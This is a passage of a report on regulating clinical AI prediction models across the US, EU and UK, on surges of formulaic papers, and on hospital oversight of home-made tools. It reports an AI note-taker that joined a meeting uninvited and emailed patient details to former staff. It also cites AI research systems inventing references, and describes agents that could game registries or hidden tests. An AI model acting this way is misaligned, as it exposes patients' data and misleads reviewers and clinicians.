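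A manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce its authorisation requirement while patients in ACCESS use the device. In return, the manufacturer collects data on how the device performs and shares it with the agency. JD Supra's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* says the waiver can also cover the FDA's rules on informed consent and ethics review.

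The pilot is still small. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) dates the first selection to 22 July, and Healthtech Analytics' *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) counted four companies by 8 September, including the glucose monitor maker Dexcom. The FDA expects to admit up to about 10 American manufacturers in each clinical area and to screen out devices that could pose a serious risk. When the law firm ArentFox Schiff published its briefing *Staying on TEMPO*, before the first selection, the agency had not specified how much evidence a company needs to get in.

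A hospital sepsis alert would not qualify for the pilot, because sepsis is an emergency and not a chronic condition. Blood pressure often falls after patients enrol in any programme, so the pilot's results will show little about whether a qualifying device works unless manufacturers also collect data on similar patients without it.

### The consultation on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October.

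The paper concerns what a finished device does. Using a language model to write the code for a sepsis predictor does not make the predictor a generative device, so the ordinary rules apply. The consultation would matter for a device such as a chatbot that reads the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis to the nurse.

The paper's central idea is to rate each software function on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting without a person, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Functions that rate higher on either scale could need more evidence. Covington notes that the paper does not explain which functions count as devices, how the scales relate to device classes I to III, or how much testing each combination of ratings would need.

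The paper also suggests a "competency-based approach" to testing, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to how doctors are assessed. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, a device would be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. The FDA would evaluate the product users receive, not just the underlying language model.

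The most consequential question for untested models is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for close monitoring afterwards. This would suit products whose mistakes show up quickly, but it would work badly for a sepsis alert that fails to fire, because staff may never learn that it should have. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the FDA's paper. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

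More than 500 comments came in, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict.

- **Provider groups** want the technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.
- **The American Medical Association**, the country's largest organisation of doctors, supports innovation but wants oversight to depend on risk, according to the AMA's own summary of its position.
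- **Manufacturers** are among the members that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) speaks for, along with language-model companies and health systems. The Chamber supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules, whether too loose or too tight, could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to keep software that is not legally a device out of the framework.

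The doctors and manufacturers hold similar positions on risk, but their dispute over liability is harder to settle. If a hospital adjusts a vendor's prompt or threshold and the tool then misses a case, the hospital and the vendor can each blame the other. This will happen more often the more freely hospitals can modify tools.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation includes prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make something a device. It has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check, so the yearly calculator for patients with diabetes would be a device in the EU, though it may be exempt in the United States.

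Rule 11 of the regulation sets the software's class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, Rule 11 puts sepsis software in class III. Under European guidance, the class also depends on how strongly the software influences the decision, so IIb is more likely for an alert that only prompts a nurse to check the patient.

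From class IIa upward, a notified body, usually a private organisation appointed by a national authority, has to assess the device before sale. The manufacturer can then apply the CE mark, which allows it to sell the device across the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including Rule 11, so a developer should check which version is in force before planning the evidence.

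Hospitals have their own route. Article 5(5) lets a health institution make and use a device without a notified body or a CE mark, on these main conditions:

- The device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- The hospital makes and uses it under a quality management system.
- The hospital does not transfer it to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
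- The hospital documents why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs as well.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The condition about the market is the hardest one for a sepsis alert to meet, because companies sell such alerts. The hospital would have to compare them with its own and show that they perform worse on its patients. The children's ward whose tool no company will make can meet the condition easily. Authorities can inspect the paperwork and member states can restrict the practice, but nobody has to approve the device before the hospital uses it.

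The AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI, and the date depends on why the system is high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment. The later one is for AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, so **2 August 2028 is the date for medical devices that need a notified body.**

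The Act's own list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a model that decides who is seen first in an emergency department could fall under the earlier date, even if a hospital built it for its own use. An alert that a hospital builds for patients already on a ward would probably not be high-risk under either heading.

Under the new duties, developers of high-risk systems will have to document how their training data was collected and where it came from. The Kaggle stroke table includes neither piece of information. The Act also lets a developer get future changes agreed at the first assessment, much like the American change plans. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to launch early.

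### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, which follow older EU directives and have no Rule 11. Software that gives decisive information for a diagnosis is in class IIa or higher and needs assessment by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. Much other decision-support software is in class I, so the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies and registers it with the regulator, the MHRA. The government has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale.

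A device that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients is outside these regulations, because nobody has placed it on the market. NHS organisations in England must still follow a clinical safety standard under which a qualified clinician assesses its hazards. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

### One sepsis alert, released three ways

Suppose a doctor uses an agent to build the sepsis alert. The code is identical in every row of the table.

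| How it is released | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the doctor's own hospital | A device. No clearance if a licensed practitioner makes it solely for their own practice. Hospital-wide use is a grey area | A device. No outside assessment if the hospital meets the conditions of Article 5(5) | Outside the device regulations |
| Posted free online for other clinicians | A device that needs clearance, because the doctor is now a manufacturer | The hospital allowance no longer applies. Needs a CE mark if the supply is part of a commercial activity, even a free one. An academic posting is a grey area | Free supply still counts as placing on the market, so the doctor has a manufacturer's duties |
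| Sold | Class II, normally with 510(k) clearance | Class IIb or III, with a notified body. AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 | Class I by self-declaration, or class IIa or higher with an approved body |

In the United States, the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* does not treat doctors as manufacturers if they make software for their own practice, even if colleagues in their group practice also use it. Doctors who promote the software for general use by other doctors do become manufacturers. The policy does not specify whether a hospital with 2,000 staff counts as one practice.

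An outside reviewer is most likely to check the alert before patients are exposed if it is sold, although in Great Britain a class I alert needs only the manufacturer's own declaration. In the top row, the law leaves the check to the hospital. In the middle row, the doctor usually needs permission but can upload the alert without it, and a regulator would have to find the page afterwards. A doctor who posts the code purely as research, with no claim that it is fit for clinical use, may not have released a device. A hospital that then downloads the code and switches it on takes over the maker's responsibilities, perhaps without realising.

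### What 1,357 authorised devices have behind them

A device that has gone through review may never have been tested to see whether it helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for such tests for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
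|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths, serious illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology had only three linked trials for its 1,059 devices, and anaesthesiology had none for its 22. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 had 500 patients or fewer. The main measure in 28 trials was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health.

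These figures are a minimum, because of how the researchers made the links. They searched PubMed automatically for device and manufacturer names together with words such as "mortality". They also collected trial registration numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes with each clearance, and then looked for papers that cited those numbers. This method can miss a trial in several ways:

- The summary dates from the clearance, so it cannot mention a trial that started later.
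- Some summaries were not available in full.
- A paper may call the model by a research name and never mention the product.
- Manufacturers may have unpublished studies, and the researchers did not systematically look for unregistered ones.

The study appears to have missed the Swedish MASAI breast-screening trial, since its table of trial locations lists none confined to a single country outside the United States. MASAI is on the same registry, and its software, Transpara, has FDA clearance. The researchers also cite an early report from the trial in their introduction.

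An earlier study that used a different method found far more prospective testing. MedTech Dive reports that of 292 devices with validation data, 148 had prospective testing and 22 had randomised trials. The study used a broader definition, counting as prospective any test in patient care or on data collected after the study began. Abulibdeh and colleagues also overcounted, since four of their 34 "prospective" trials are classed as retrospective in their own table.

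The study supports the conclusion that outcome evidence is rare, though its count of three devices may not be exact. Not every device needs such evidence. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber can be useful if the measurement is right, and a trial that counts deaths would be a poor way to check that. The study did not record how risky each device was or how independently it acted, so it cannot show how many of the missing trials matter. It also did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, which often reach the market through the same route with little evidence.

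Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis by Lee and colleagues of 950 cleared AI devices, in which 6% had a recall and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The early timing suggests that some faults would have surfaced in a longer test before sale. But a recall can be a software correction and does not always mean that patients came to harm. A low recall rate is not reassuring either, because somebody has to notice a fault first. Nurses are much less likely to notice an alert that has become badly calibrated and misses a few more cases each month than one that crashes. Home-made models barely appear in recall figures, because they have no registered manufacturer to issue a recall.

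### Lighter rules or stricter ones

Technology companies, some manufacturers and some politicians are among those who want lighter rules. According to Covington's account of the decision-support guidance, critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that were not in the law and so held back useful software. The current FDA leadership shares some of this outlook. FDA (2026) presented the generative AI paper as part of the Trump administration's aim of getting innovative medical products to market faster.

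The best argument on this side is that patients may die while a useful product awaits review. Bayesian Health's application took 13 months, during which a hospital with 33 sepsis cases a month would see about 430 cases. If the alert prevented 19 deaths per 1,000 cases, as the San Diego estimate suggests for a different model, the wait would lead to about eight avoidable deaths at that hospital alone. The argument depends on the alert being sound, which the review is supposed to determine. It is stronger for products that already have good evidence from elsewhere than for new ones.

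Abulibdeh and colleagues make the case for stricter rules. They blame the shortage of evidence on incentives, since investors reward clearance and insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not patients benefit. They also argue that the 510(k) route passes gaps in evidence from one generation of devices to the next, because a new device can rely on a predicate that nobody tested well. They want the FDA to require registration of prospective trials before clearing any class II or III AI device, and they propose three stages:

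1. Before clearance, the developer validates the device on stored data from varied patients and reports their demographics.
2. Around the time of clearance, it runs a prospective study of at least 500 people in real care.
3. After clearance, it runs a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres, with outcomes that matter to patients.

The stage before clearance is cheap and would catch many weak models. The trial is harder to justify as a uniform rule. Nearly all AI devices are in class II, so the rule would cover the heart-measuring software as well as the sepsis alert. The trial would also be too small to show whether the alert saves lives. Among 2,000 hospital stays at the Tufts rate, about 66 would involve sepsis and perhaps six of those patients would die. Even if all 2,000 patients had sepsis, the trial would have only a little over a one in four chance of detecting the San Diego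 improvement. A developer could spend years meeting the requirement and learn almost nothing about survival. The researchers acknowledge that software may be out of date by the time its trial ends.

Both sides are arguing mainly about products for sale, but that focus is less adequate now that coding agents can help hospitals build their own. When a sepsis alert took a team of engineers, most hospitals had to buy one, and the regulator saw it first. If a doctor can now build one in a day, tighter clearance alone would make home-made alerts more attractive, while lighter clearance would do nothing to check them. The European conditions for hospital-made devices are a plausible middle course. An American version could require a hospital to document its tests, explain why it did not buy a tested product, and publish a declaration for each model it makes. This would not delay a hospital that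 had done the work, and outsiders could at least find out which home-made models were in use.

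## Publishing the paper, the code and the model

A doctor who posts a sepsis alert online may be publishing a paper that describes the model, the code that trained it, and the model itself. The model is either a file of weights, which are numbers learned from patient records, or a web calculator that uses those weights.

| What the doctor publishes | What a stranger can do with it | Who usually checks it first | What happens if the doctor withdraws it |
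|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Cite it or include it in a review | Peer reviewers at a journal, or brief screeners at a preprint server | A notice appears, but earlier citations remain |
| Code | Rerun the analysis, look for mistakes or train a new model | Nobody | Copies remain |
| Weights | Score a patient the same day, or adapt the model and pass it on | Nobody | Copies keep working |
| Web calculator | Score a patient the same day without any technical skill | Nobody | It stops working for everyone |

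A paper that prints a full risk formula also releases the model. This is often good, because outsiders are more likely to test a model published in a usable form. Safeguards on publication therefore have to discourage use on patients without preventing outsiders from testing the model.

### The surge of formulaic papers

The best-documented surge is in papers that use NHANES, a US government survey that interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the results, and free software loads them directly into an analysis program. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that linked a single factor in the survey to a single health condition. They found 341 published over ten years, most of them recent.

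| Year | Single-factor NHANES papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | About 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, up to 9 October | 190 |

These papers report associations and do not build prediction models, but they are made in the same way as a quickly built model, from public data, standard code and text that a language model can write. Papers using the data behind many clinical models are also increasing quickly. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) compared publication counts for 36 health datasets with forecasts from earlier years. Nine datasets were well above trend. One was MIMIC, the Boston hospital records that many sepsis models use, which had 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Together, the nine had 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,600 more than forecast. Some of that growth may have good causes,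 such as new data releases, and the researchers counted papers without judging each one.

Papers that each look reasonable alone can be misleading together. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked depression to a single factor, such as blood cadmium or vitamin C in the diet. Each link had passed the usual statistical test, which a factor with no real link passes about one time in 20. When the researchers treated the 28 as a single search and applied a stricter standard, only 13 links passed. Many papers also used only part of the survey. Of 14 papers on one blood marker of inflammation, ten left out available years of data, and two papers on the marker's link with diabetes used different years.

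Duplicates make a weak finding look well supported. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, counted NHANES papers that analysed the same factor and outcome as another paper. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three papers reported that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more careful analysis found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet and whether people could afford enough food. The three papers had 30 citations in total, and the more careful analysis had two.

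Nobody can tell from these counts how many of the papers AI wrote. Some may come from paper mills, companies that sell authorship of mass-produced manuscripts, and others from honest researchers new to the field. Maupin and colleagues showed how easy duplication has become. They had language models rewrite three published NHANES papers, which took about two hours per paper, including corrections by hand. When they ran the results through a leading plagiarism checker, no single source matched more than 5% of the text, too little to raise a flag.

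### What journals did

*More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed editorial processes at some journals. Studies using FAERS, the FDA's database of suspected drug side effects that health professionals and patients report voluntarily, have also surged. *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (Retraction Watch, 2025) counts about 100 such studies in 2021 and 600 in 2024. One of them listed a lung condition as a side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition.

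Journals have responded in three main ways:

- **Refusing the type of study.** *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped considering uninvited FAERS studies of this kind in July 2025. They had made up nearly 60% of its papers the year before, although it was rejecting more than 80% of submissions.
- **Requiring new evidence.** Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, requires authors who run simple analyses of public health data to add an independent validation or data from their own institution.
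- **Setting a higher bar for the question.** PLOS, a non-profit publisher, now checks whether such studies have a legitimate research question and whether the data is too old. The German medical site DocCheck reports that PLOS editors will reject these papers automatically unless the authors have done further work to show that the result is robust.

The Frontiers rule has the best figures. It first applied to Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic differences to judge whether a risk factor causes a disease. According to *Cutting through fast-churn science* (Frontiers Communications, 2025), submissions of these studies fell by 61% in the first month. The publisher rejected 5,513 of them in just over a year, along with 1,382 NHANES papers after it extended the rule in May 2025. These are the publisher's own numbers. Frontiers journals had published 29% of the duplicates that Maupin's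 team found, although Frontiers notes that those papers came before the rule. Maupin and colleagues suspect that such rules may have diverted weak papers to other publishers without reducing their number.

NCHS, the agency that runs NHANES, has kept the survey's data open. In guidance for editors, NCHS (2026) notes that once the data is public, analysts and the institutions that publish their work are responsible for sound analysis. It lists errors to look for, such as ignoring the survey weights that make the sample represent the US population. A reviewer can check for these errors in minutes, but doing so doesn't show whether the study was worth doing.

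### Rules on AI-written work

Preprint servers post papers before peer review, so a rise in submissions affects them first. The largest, arXiv, covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and hosts many papers on medical AI. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

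arXiv responded to this pressure with two rules. Since May 2026, authors have risked a one-year ban if a paper contains clear evidence that they did not check a language model's output, though they may still use AI. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director as setting the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Since October, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month, including rejected papers.

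The ban catches careless authors, but it will catch fewer as the tools improve. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (2026) compared six AI research systems on tasks that used NHANES data, and between 2.9% and 36.8% of their references were false. Adding agents to check and repair the best system's references raised its citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. Such repairs remove the false references that moderators look for, but a paper with perfect references can still describe a model with data leakage, which could harm patients. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) also doubt that anyone can police the ban at scale.

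The monthly limit restricts careful and careless authors equally. Avasthi (2026), who wrote the criticism with help from Claude, objects that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how quickly science enters the record. Because the limit applies to each submitter, a laboratory with ten members could still post 240 papers a year. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

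The main preprint server for medicine, medRxiv, relies more on labels and declarations. Each paper has a notice that it has not been peer reviewed and should not guide clinical practice. Authors must confirm that they obtained ethical approval and followed the relevant reporting guidelines, but moderators cannot verify most of these confirmations.

Leading medical journals let authors use AI but hold them responsible for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many of these journals follow, does not accept an AI tool as an author and asks authors to disclose how they used one. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires this disclosure as a separate statement in the manuscript. The JAMA Network journals also forbid reviewers to paste a manuscript into an outside chatbot, because the text is confidential.

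Disclosure rules depend on honesty, and early evidence suggests that compliance is poor. The Scientist describes a study in which more than 3,500 journals required disclosure, but most papers with suspected AI text disclosed nothing, whether or not the journal had a policy. The detection method could not separate AI-polished English from fully generated text, so some of those authors may have had little to disclose. For a clinical model, whether an agent chose the patients and wrote the analysis matters much more than whether it improved the prose.

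Some developers of AI scientist systems have been cautious about publishing. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes submitting three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop with the organisers' consent. One scored above the acceptance threshold, but the team had decided in advance to withdraw all three, to avoid setting a precedent before there were standards for disclosure. The Medical AI Scientist team, however, reported its accepted conference paper as evidence of quality.

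Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer. It predicted a leading conference's decisions about as accurately as human reviewers did, but it accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and 52% for the most recent year. In an experiment at another conference, two human committees judged the same papers, and 17% of those rejected by one were accepted by the other. The comparison is rough, and a rejected paper is not necessarily unsound. But a reviewer that accepts about half of the rejected papers is a poor filter for overloaded journals when the number of weak papers is rising.

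### Complete reports and sound models

Two tools help editors and readers judge a paper about a prediction model. TRIPOD+AI, the 27-item checklist that Gibson's team used on the Kaggle tables, is for checking what the paper reports. It covers the origin of the data, the full model, its performance, and whether the protocol and code are available. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 update of the tool that reviewers used on the covid-19 models, is for judging the study itself. It has separate questions about how researchers developed the model and how they tested it. The questions include whether each predictor would be available at the moment of prediction and whether enough patients had the outcome.

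Many authors do not even report their models fully. For example, most of the articles that Arshi and colleagues followed up left out the complete formula.

Agents could fix much of this, which would help readers but make the checklist a weaker filter. Suppose that 60% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones come with a complete report. Accepting only complete reports would then triple the odds that an accepted model is sound. If agents wrote complete reports for every model, this rule would not change the odds, though an incomplete report would still be a good reason to reject a paper.

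The model that predicted death from diagnosis codes shows the difference between the two tools. Its developers could have reported the source, predictors, sample and score fully and accurately. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI would have to ask when each code entered the record, and answering that requires knowing how hospitals assign codes. An agent can fill in the PROBAST+AI form, but one that has already missed the leakage will probably miss it again.

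### Weights and calculators

Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face host weights for free. Anyone with an account can upload a model, and no clinician looks at it first. The main documentation is the model card, a page that is supposed to describe what the model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it should not be used. Uploaders write their own cards and can leave them nearly empty. They can also gate a model, requiring users to give contact details or wait for approval before downloading it.

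Most of the evidence on how clinical models spread this way is indirect. The counts of ready-to-use covid-19 models and of tools built on the Kaggle tables come from searching papers, so they miss models uploaded without a paper. Coding agents make it easier to release a model that way, because a developer who only wants to share a tool no longer needs a journal.

Agents can write the cards too. *AutoScientists* produces one automatically with each finished model, along with a log of every experiment and a list of the directions that failed. The paper lists the card's main technical parts as the model's design, its training procedure, its data and its scores. Intended use is not on that list, and an agent cannot supply it from a training log. For a sepsis alert, the card should at least give:

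- the patients and the decision that the model is for, and the patients it should not be used on
- the origin of the data and the rule that defined sepsis
- the alert threshold, with the share of cases caught and the false alerts per true one at that threshold
- each hospital that has tested the model, with the result, or a plain statement that none has
- the version, the date and a person to contact about faults

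*AutoScientists* advises in its impact statement that nobody should treat its biomedical results as ready for clinical use without expert review and independent validation. It also lists safeguards that the team did not evaluate, including hidden test sets, human approval of sensitive actions and independent replication. The advice is sound, but anyone can use the public code without following it, and it appears after the reference list. A clinician who receives only the weights from a colleague may never see it.

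### Six safeguards and the ways round them

**Registration before development.** A developer would post the model's profile in a public register before training starts. Readers could then see whether the outcome or the threshold changed later, and how many registered models were never published. This takes little extra work if the team has already written a profile. However, public data is available before registration, so a developer can find a good result first and register it afterwards. An agent could also register 60 versions and publish one.

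Spick and colleagues want to pair registration with controlled access, so that the data's owner knows who asked for what and when. The evidence on access control alone is mixed. The number of papers grew little for some datasets that require an application, such as the US cancer registry SEER (by a factor of 1.1). But it grew by a factor of 2.3 for MIMIC, which requires credentials, and by a factor of eight for TriNetX, a network of hospital records open only to licensed institutions. Access control works best if the owner also asks for the research question and later compares it with the paper.

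**Mandatory logs and code.** Luo and colleagues want journals to require the full log and the code for any study that an AI scientist system conducts. In their tests, logs helped to expose selective reporting and badly chosen datasets, and code helped to expose programming mistakes. Agents already record their work, so developers would mainly have to remove patient details from the files. Journals would have more work to do. If a journal received 1,000 such studies and half were sound, a checker with a 30% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 150 of them, and people would have to review those. A journal that bars outside chatbots would also have to run the checker itself.

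A dishonest team can run the whole search ten times and submit the log of the best run. An outside scoring program that holds the test labels, like the one in *AIRA2*, prevents this because it counts every attempt.

**External validation as a condition of acceptance.** This is the only safeguard on the list that tests the model on other patients, and the Frontiers figures suggest that it deters weak submissions. But it could shut out useful early work. A FAERS analysis linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, and this warning was valuable before later studies supported it. Developers can get round the rule by testing at several outside hospitals and reporting only the best result, or by using a second public file derived from the first. Editors should therefore ask how many outside tests the team ran and where each file came from.

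A visible "not for clinical use" label is easy to add and leaves researchers free to test the model, but people may ignore it. One of the two Kaggle tables was labelled for educational use only, and researchers still built clinical models on it. Labels also disappear when people copy a file. It would help if calculators printed "untested on patients outside the developer's hospital" beside every risk they show. Anyone with the code could remove that line, but they would have to do so deliberately, which would at least make clear who was responsible.

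**Gated release of weights.** If users have to identify themselves, the developer can warn them about a fault and can refuse a clinic that wants to use an untested model on patients. However, independent testers may wait weeks for approval, or never get it if the developer fears a bad result. A neutral body such as a university library could decide instead. An approved user can still pass the file on. More importantly, gating the weights achieves little if the code and data are public, because an agent could retrain a similar image model for about $80 of computing at the rates of the Aachen experiments. Gating makes the most difference for models trained on private records.

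**Linked retraction notices.** When a journal retracts a paper, the code, weights and calculators based on it usually stay online. Two stroke calculators built on the Kaggle data were still online when Gibson's team published its study. If the paper and everything built from it shared an identifier, hosting sites could show the retraction notice automatically, and calculators could check for one before giving a result. The notice would not reach downloaded weights unless the software running them made the same check.

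A bigger limit is that journals rarely retract papers for being useless. By September 2025, Retraction Watch knew of only two retractions among the FAERS studies. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who studies the surge, said there was usually no fraud to justify a retraction: "It's useless papers, but they are not fake." Hosting sites therefore need a label, separate from retraction, for models that failed an outside test, so that users learn of a poor result even when nobody did anything wrong.

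If only some of these rules are feasible, the outside test and the record of attempts should come first, because they produce evidence that the developer does not control. Labels, gates and linked notices mainly limit the damage after a weak model has been released.

### Who can afford the rules

Stricter rules could favour rich institutions. Coding agents have recently made it possible for a doctor at a small clinic in a poor country to build a model, but that doctor may have only a laptop and a public dataset. A university hospital can use its own records or ask a partner for more. If journals demand data from a second hospital, the doctor cannot publish, and the literature loses research on questions that rich institutions never study.

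The objection applies most to external validation and least to logs and registration, which need little money. Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes works with public data, says in NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* that checklists are slow to complete but make for good work. She considers the new policies reasonable.

Weak papers come from richer countries as well as poorer ones. Chinese institutions account for much of the growth in Spick's count, but TriNetX papers with a US-based senior author also rose, from 205 in 2022 to 1,309 in 2025, and many were aimed at conferences. Promotion systems that reward the number of papers are a common cause in both countries. In *Generative AI and Medical Manuscript Integrity*, Aranovich, Abbou and Kessel (2026) call for reform of those systems alongside better screening.

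Lax rules also pose the greatest risk to patients in poorer countries. Hospitals there may not record the predictors that a model needs, as the covid-19 validation showed, so a model built elsewhere and posted without outside testing is least likely to suit them.

Journals can reduce the unfairness by requiring external validation only when authors recommend using the model on patients, whoever those authors are. They could publish a method or a first result without it, as long as the paper's title and abstract make clear that the model has not been externally validated.

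A shared testing service would help more. Several hospitals, including some in poorer countries, could each keep a set of records that never leaves the hospital. A developer would send in a finished model, a program would score it at every site, and the service would publish all the results. The doctor with the laptop could then get the same test as the university hospital. An agent could do most of the computing, so the main costs would be collecting the records and keeping them up to date. The service would have to limit each team to one or two attempts, or agents would soon tune their models to the hidden records.

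## Deciding on use in a hospital and watching the model afterwards

When a hospital builds its own clinical model, nobody outside the hospital may have reviewed it before staff use it on patients. The hospital's own committee then has to do the checks that a regulator would do for many commercial products. ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office, reports from a national survey that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their health record systems in 2024. Half of those hospitals had developed models themselves, so committees had to decide whether to use home-made models before coding agents made such decisions common.

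### Finding the tools already in use

The committee needs a list of tools, including the unofficial ones. Two company surveys from 2026 suggest that the list will be longer than managers expect. In Paubox's *The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (2026), 38% of 151 healthcare organisations said their clinical staff built software with AI coding assistants, and 76% had built at least six tools in the past year. Paubox surveyed only organisations that already used these assistants, so the share across all hospitals is probably lower. The survey's product categories include data links, patient forms and chatbots but not prediction models, so it doesn't measure how many clinicians have built one.

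The other survey is from Imprivata, which sells login software. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 72% of the 250 American health leaders surveyed saw AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval at least occasionally. Brinsa also describes a case from Ontario in September 2024, when an AI note-taker joined an online ward meeting about liver patients through the calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital 15 months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there.

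Nobody at that meeting had invited the note-taker, so asking staff would not have found it. The IT department can also list every account and program that reads patient records, and every connection to a language-model company. Neither search will find a model that a doctor runs on a laptop with data from an exported spreadsheet. The committee depends on staff to declare such tools, and they are more likely to do so if they won't be punished.

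Hospital staff have received mixed advice about AI tools. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine has a training session, *The Future Is Prompted*, on building healthcare apps by prompting. Moore (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Agentic AI are Changing Strategy for Commercial AI Adoption*, encourages health systems to experiment quickly and build their own tools where doing so gives them an advantage. Others stress control. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) tells hospital leaders to set up oversight by several professions early. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, examines every AI tool before trainees can use it.

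In England, SSLMCs, a body that represents family doctors, tells practices to complete a data protection assessment and a clinical safety case before using AI to transcribe consultations. The rule requiring a safety case also covers home-made tools, but many organisations don't follow it. Digital Health News reported the scale of the problem in *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* (DHTs are digital health technologies). BMJ Group (2026) quotes researchers who found NHS organisations "systematically failing to comply" with digital safety standards. They want central assessment of products, local risk management and a regulator with enforcement powers.

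### Sorting the list and questioning the builder

Pujol and colleagues divide tools into administrative and clinical, which is a good start, but some clinical tools look administrative. A program that summarises a patient's notes for the next shift could leave out an allergy. The committee should therefore sort each tool by what would happen to a patient if its output were wrong and nobody noticed.

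A clinician who builds a tool that could cause harm should answer the questions below. The example is a sepsis alert that a doctor made in a weekend.

| Question | Answer that lets the review continue | Answer that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision does it change, and for whom? | A profile dated before the first result | "It predicts sepsis" |
| Where did the training data come from? | This hospital's records, with known dates and a rule for who had sepsis | A public file that nobody can trace |
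| Could the model see later information? | Alarms stay the same when the end of each record is deleted | The builder can't list the inputs |
| How many versions did the agent try? | A full log, with one use of the test set | No log |
| How does it do on current patients? | A silent trial with at least 100 sepsis cases | No plan for one |
| Who can switch it off at night? | A named person and a deputy | Only the doctor who built it |

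Because an agent may have written the answers, the committee should check a few against the files, starting with the date the builder first opened the test set. It should also ask the clinician who built the model to explain its inputs in person, because a builder who can't explain them won't be able to tell when one has gone wrong.

### Testing on the hospital's own patients

ASTP asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. The table gives the 2024 results. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive models and count those that did the check for most or all of their models.

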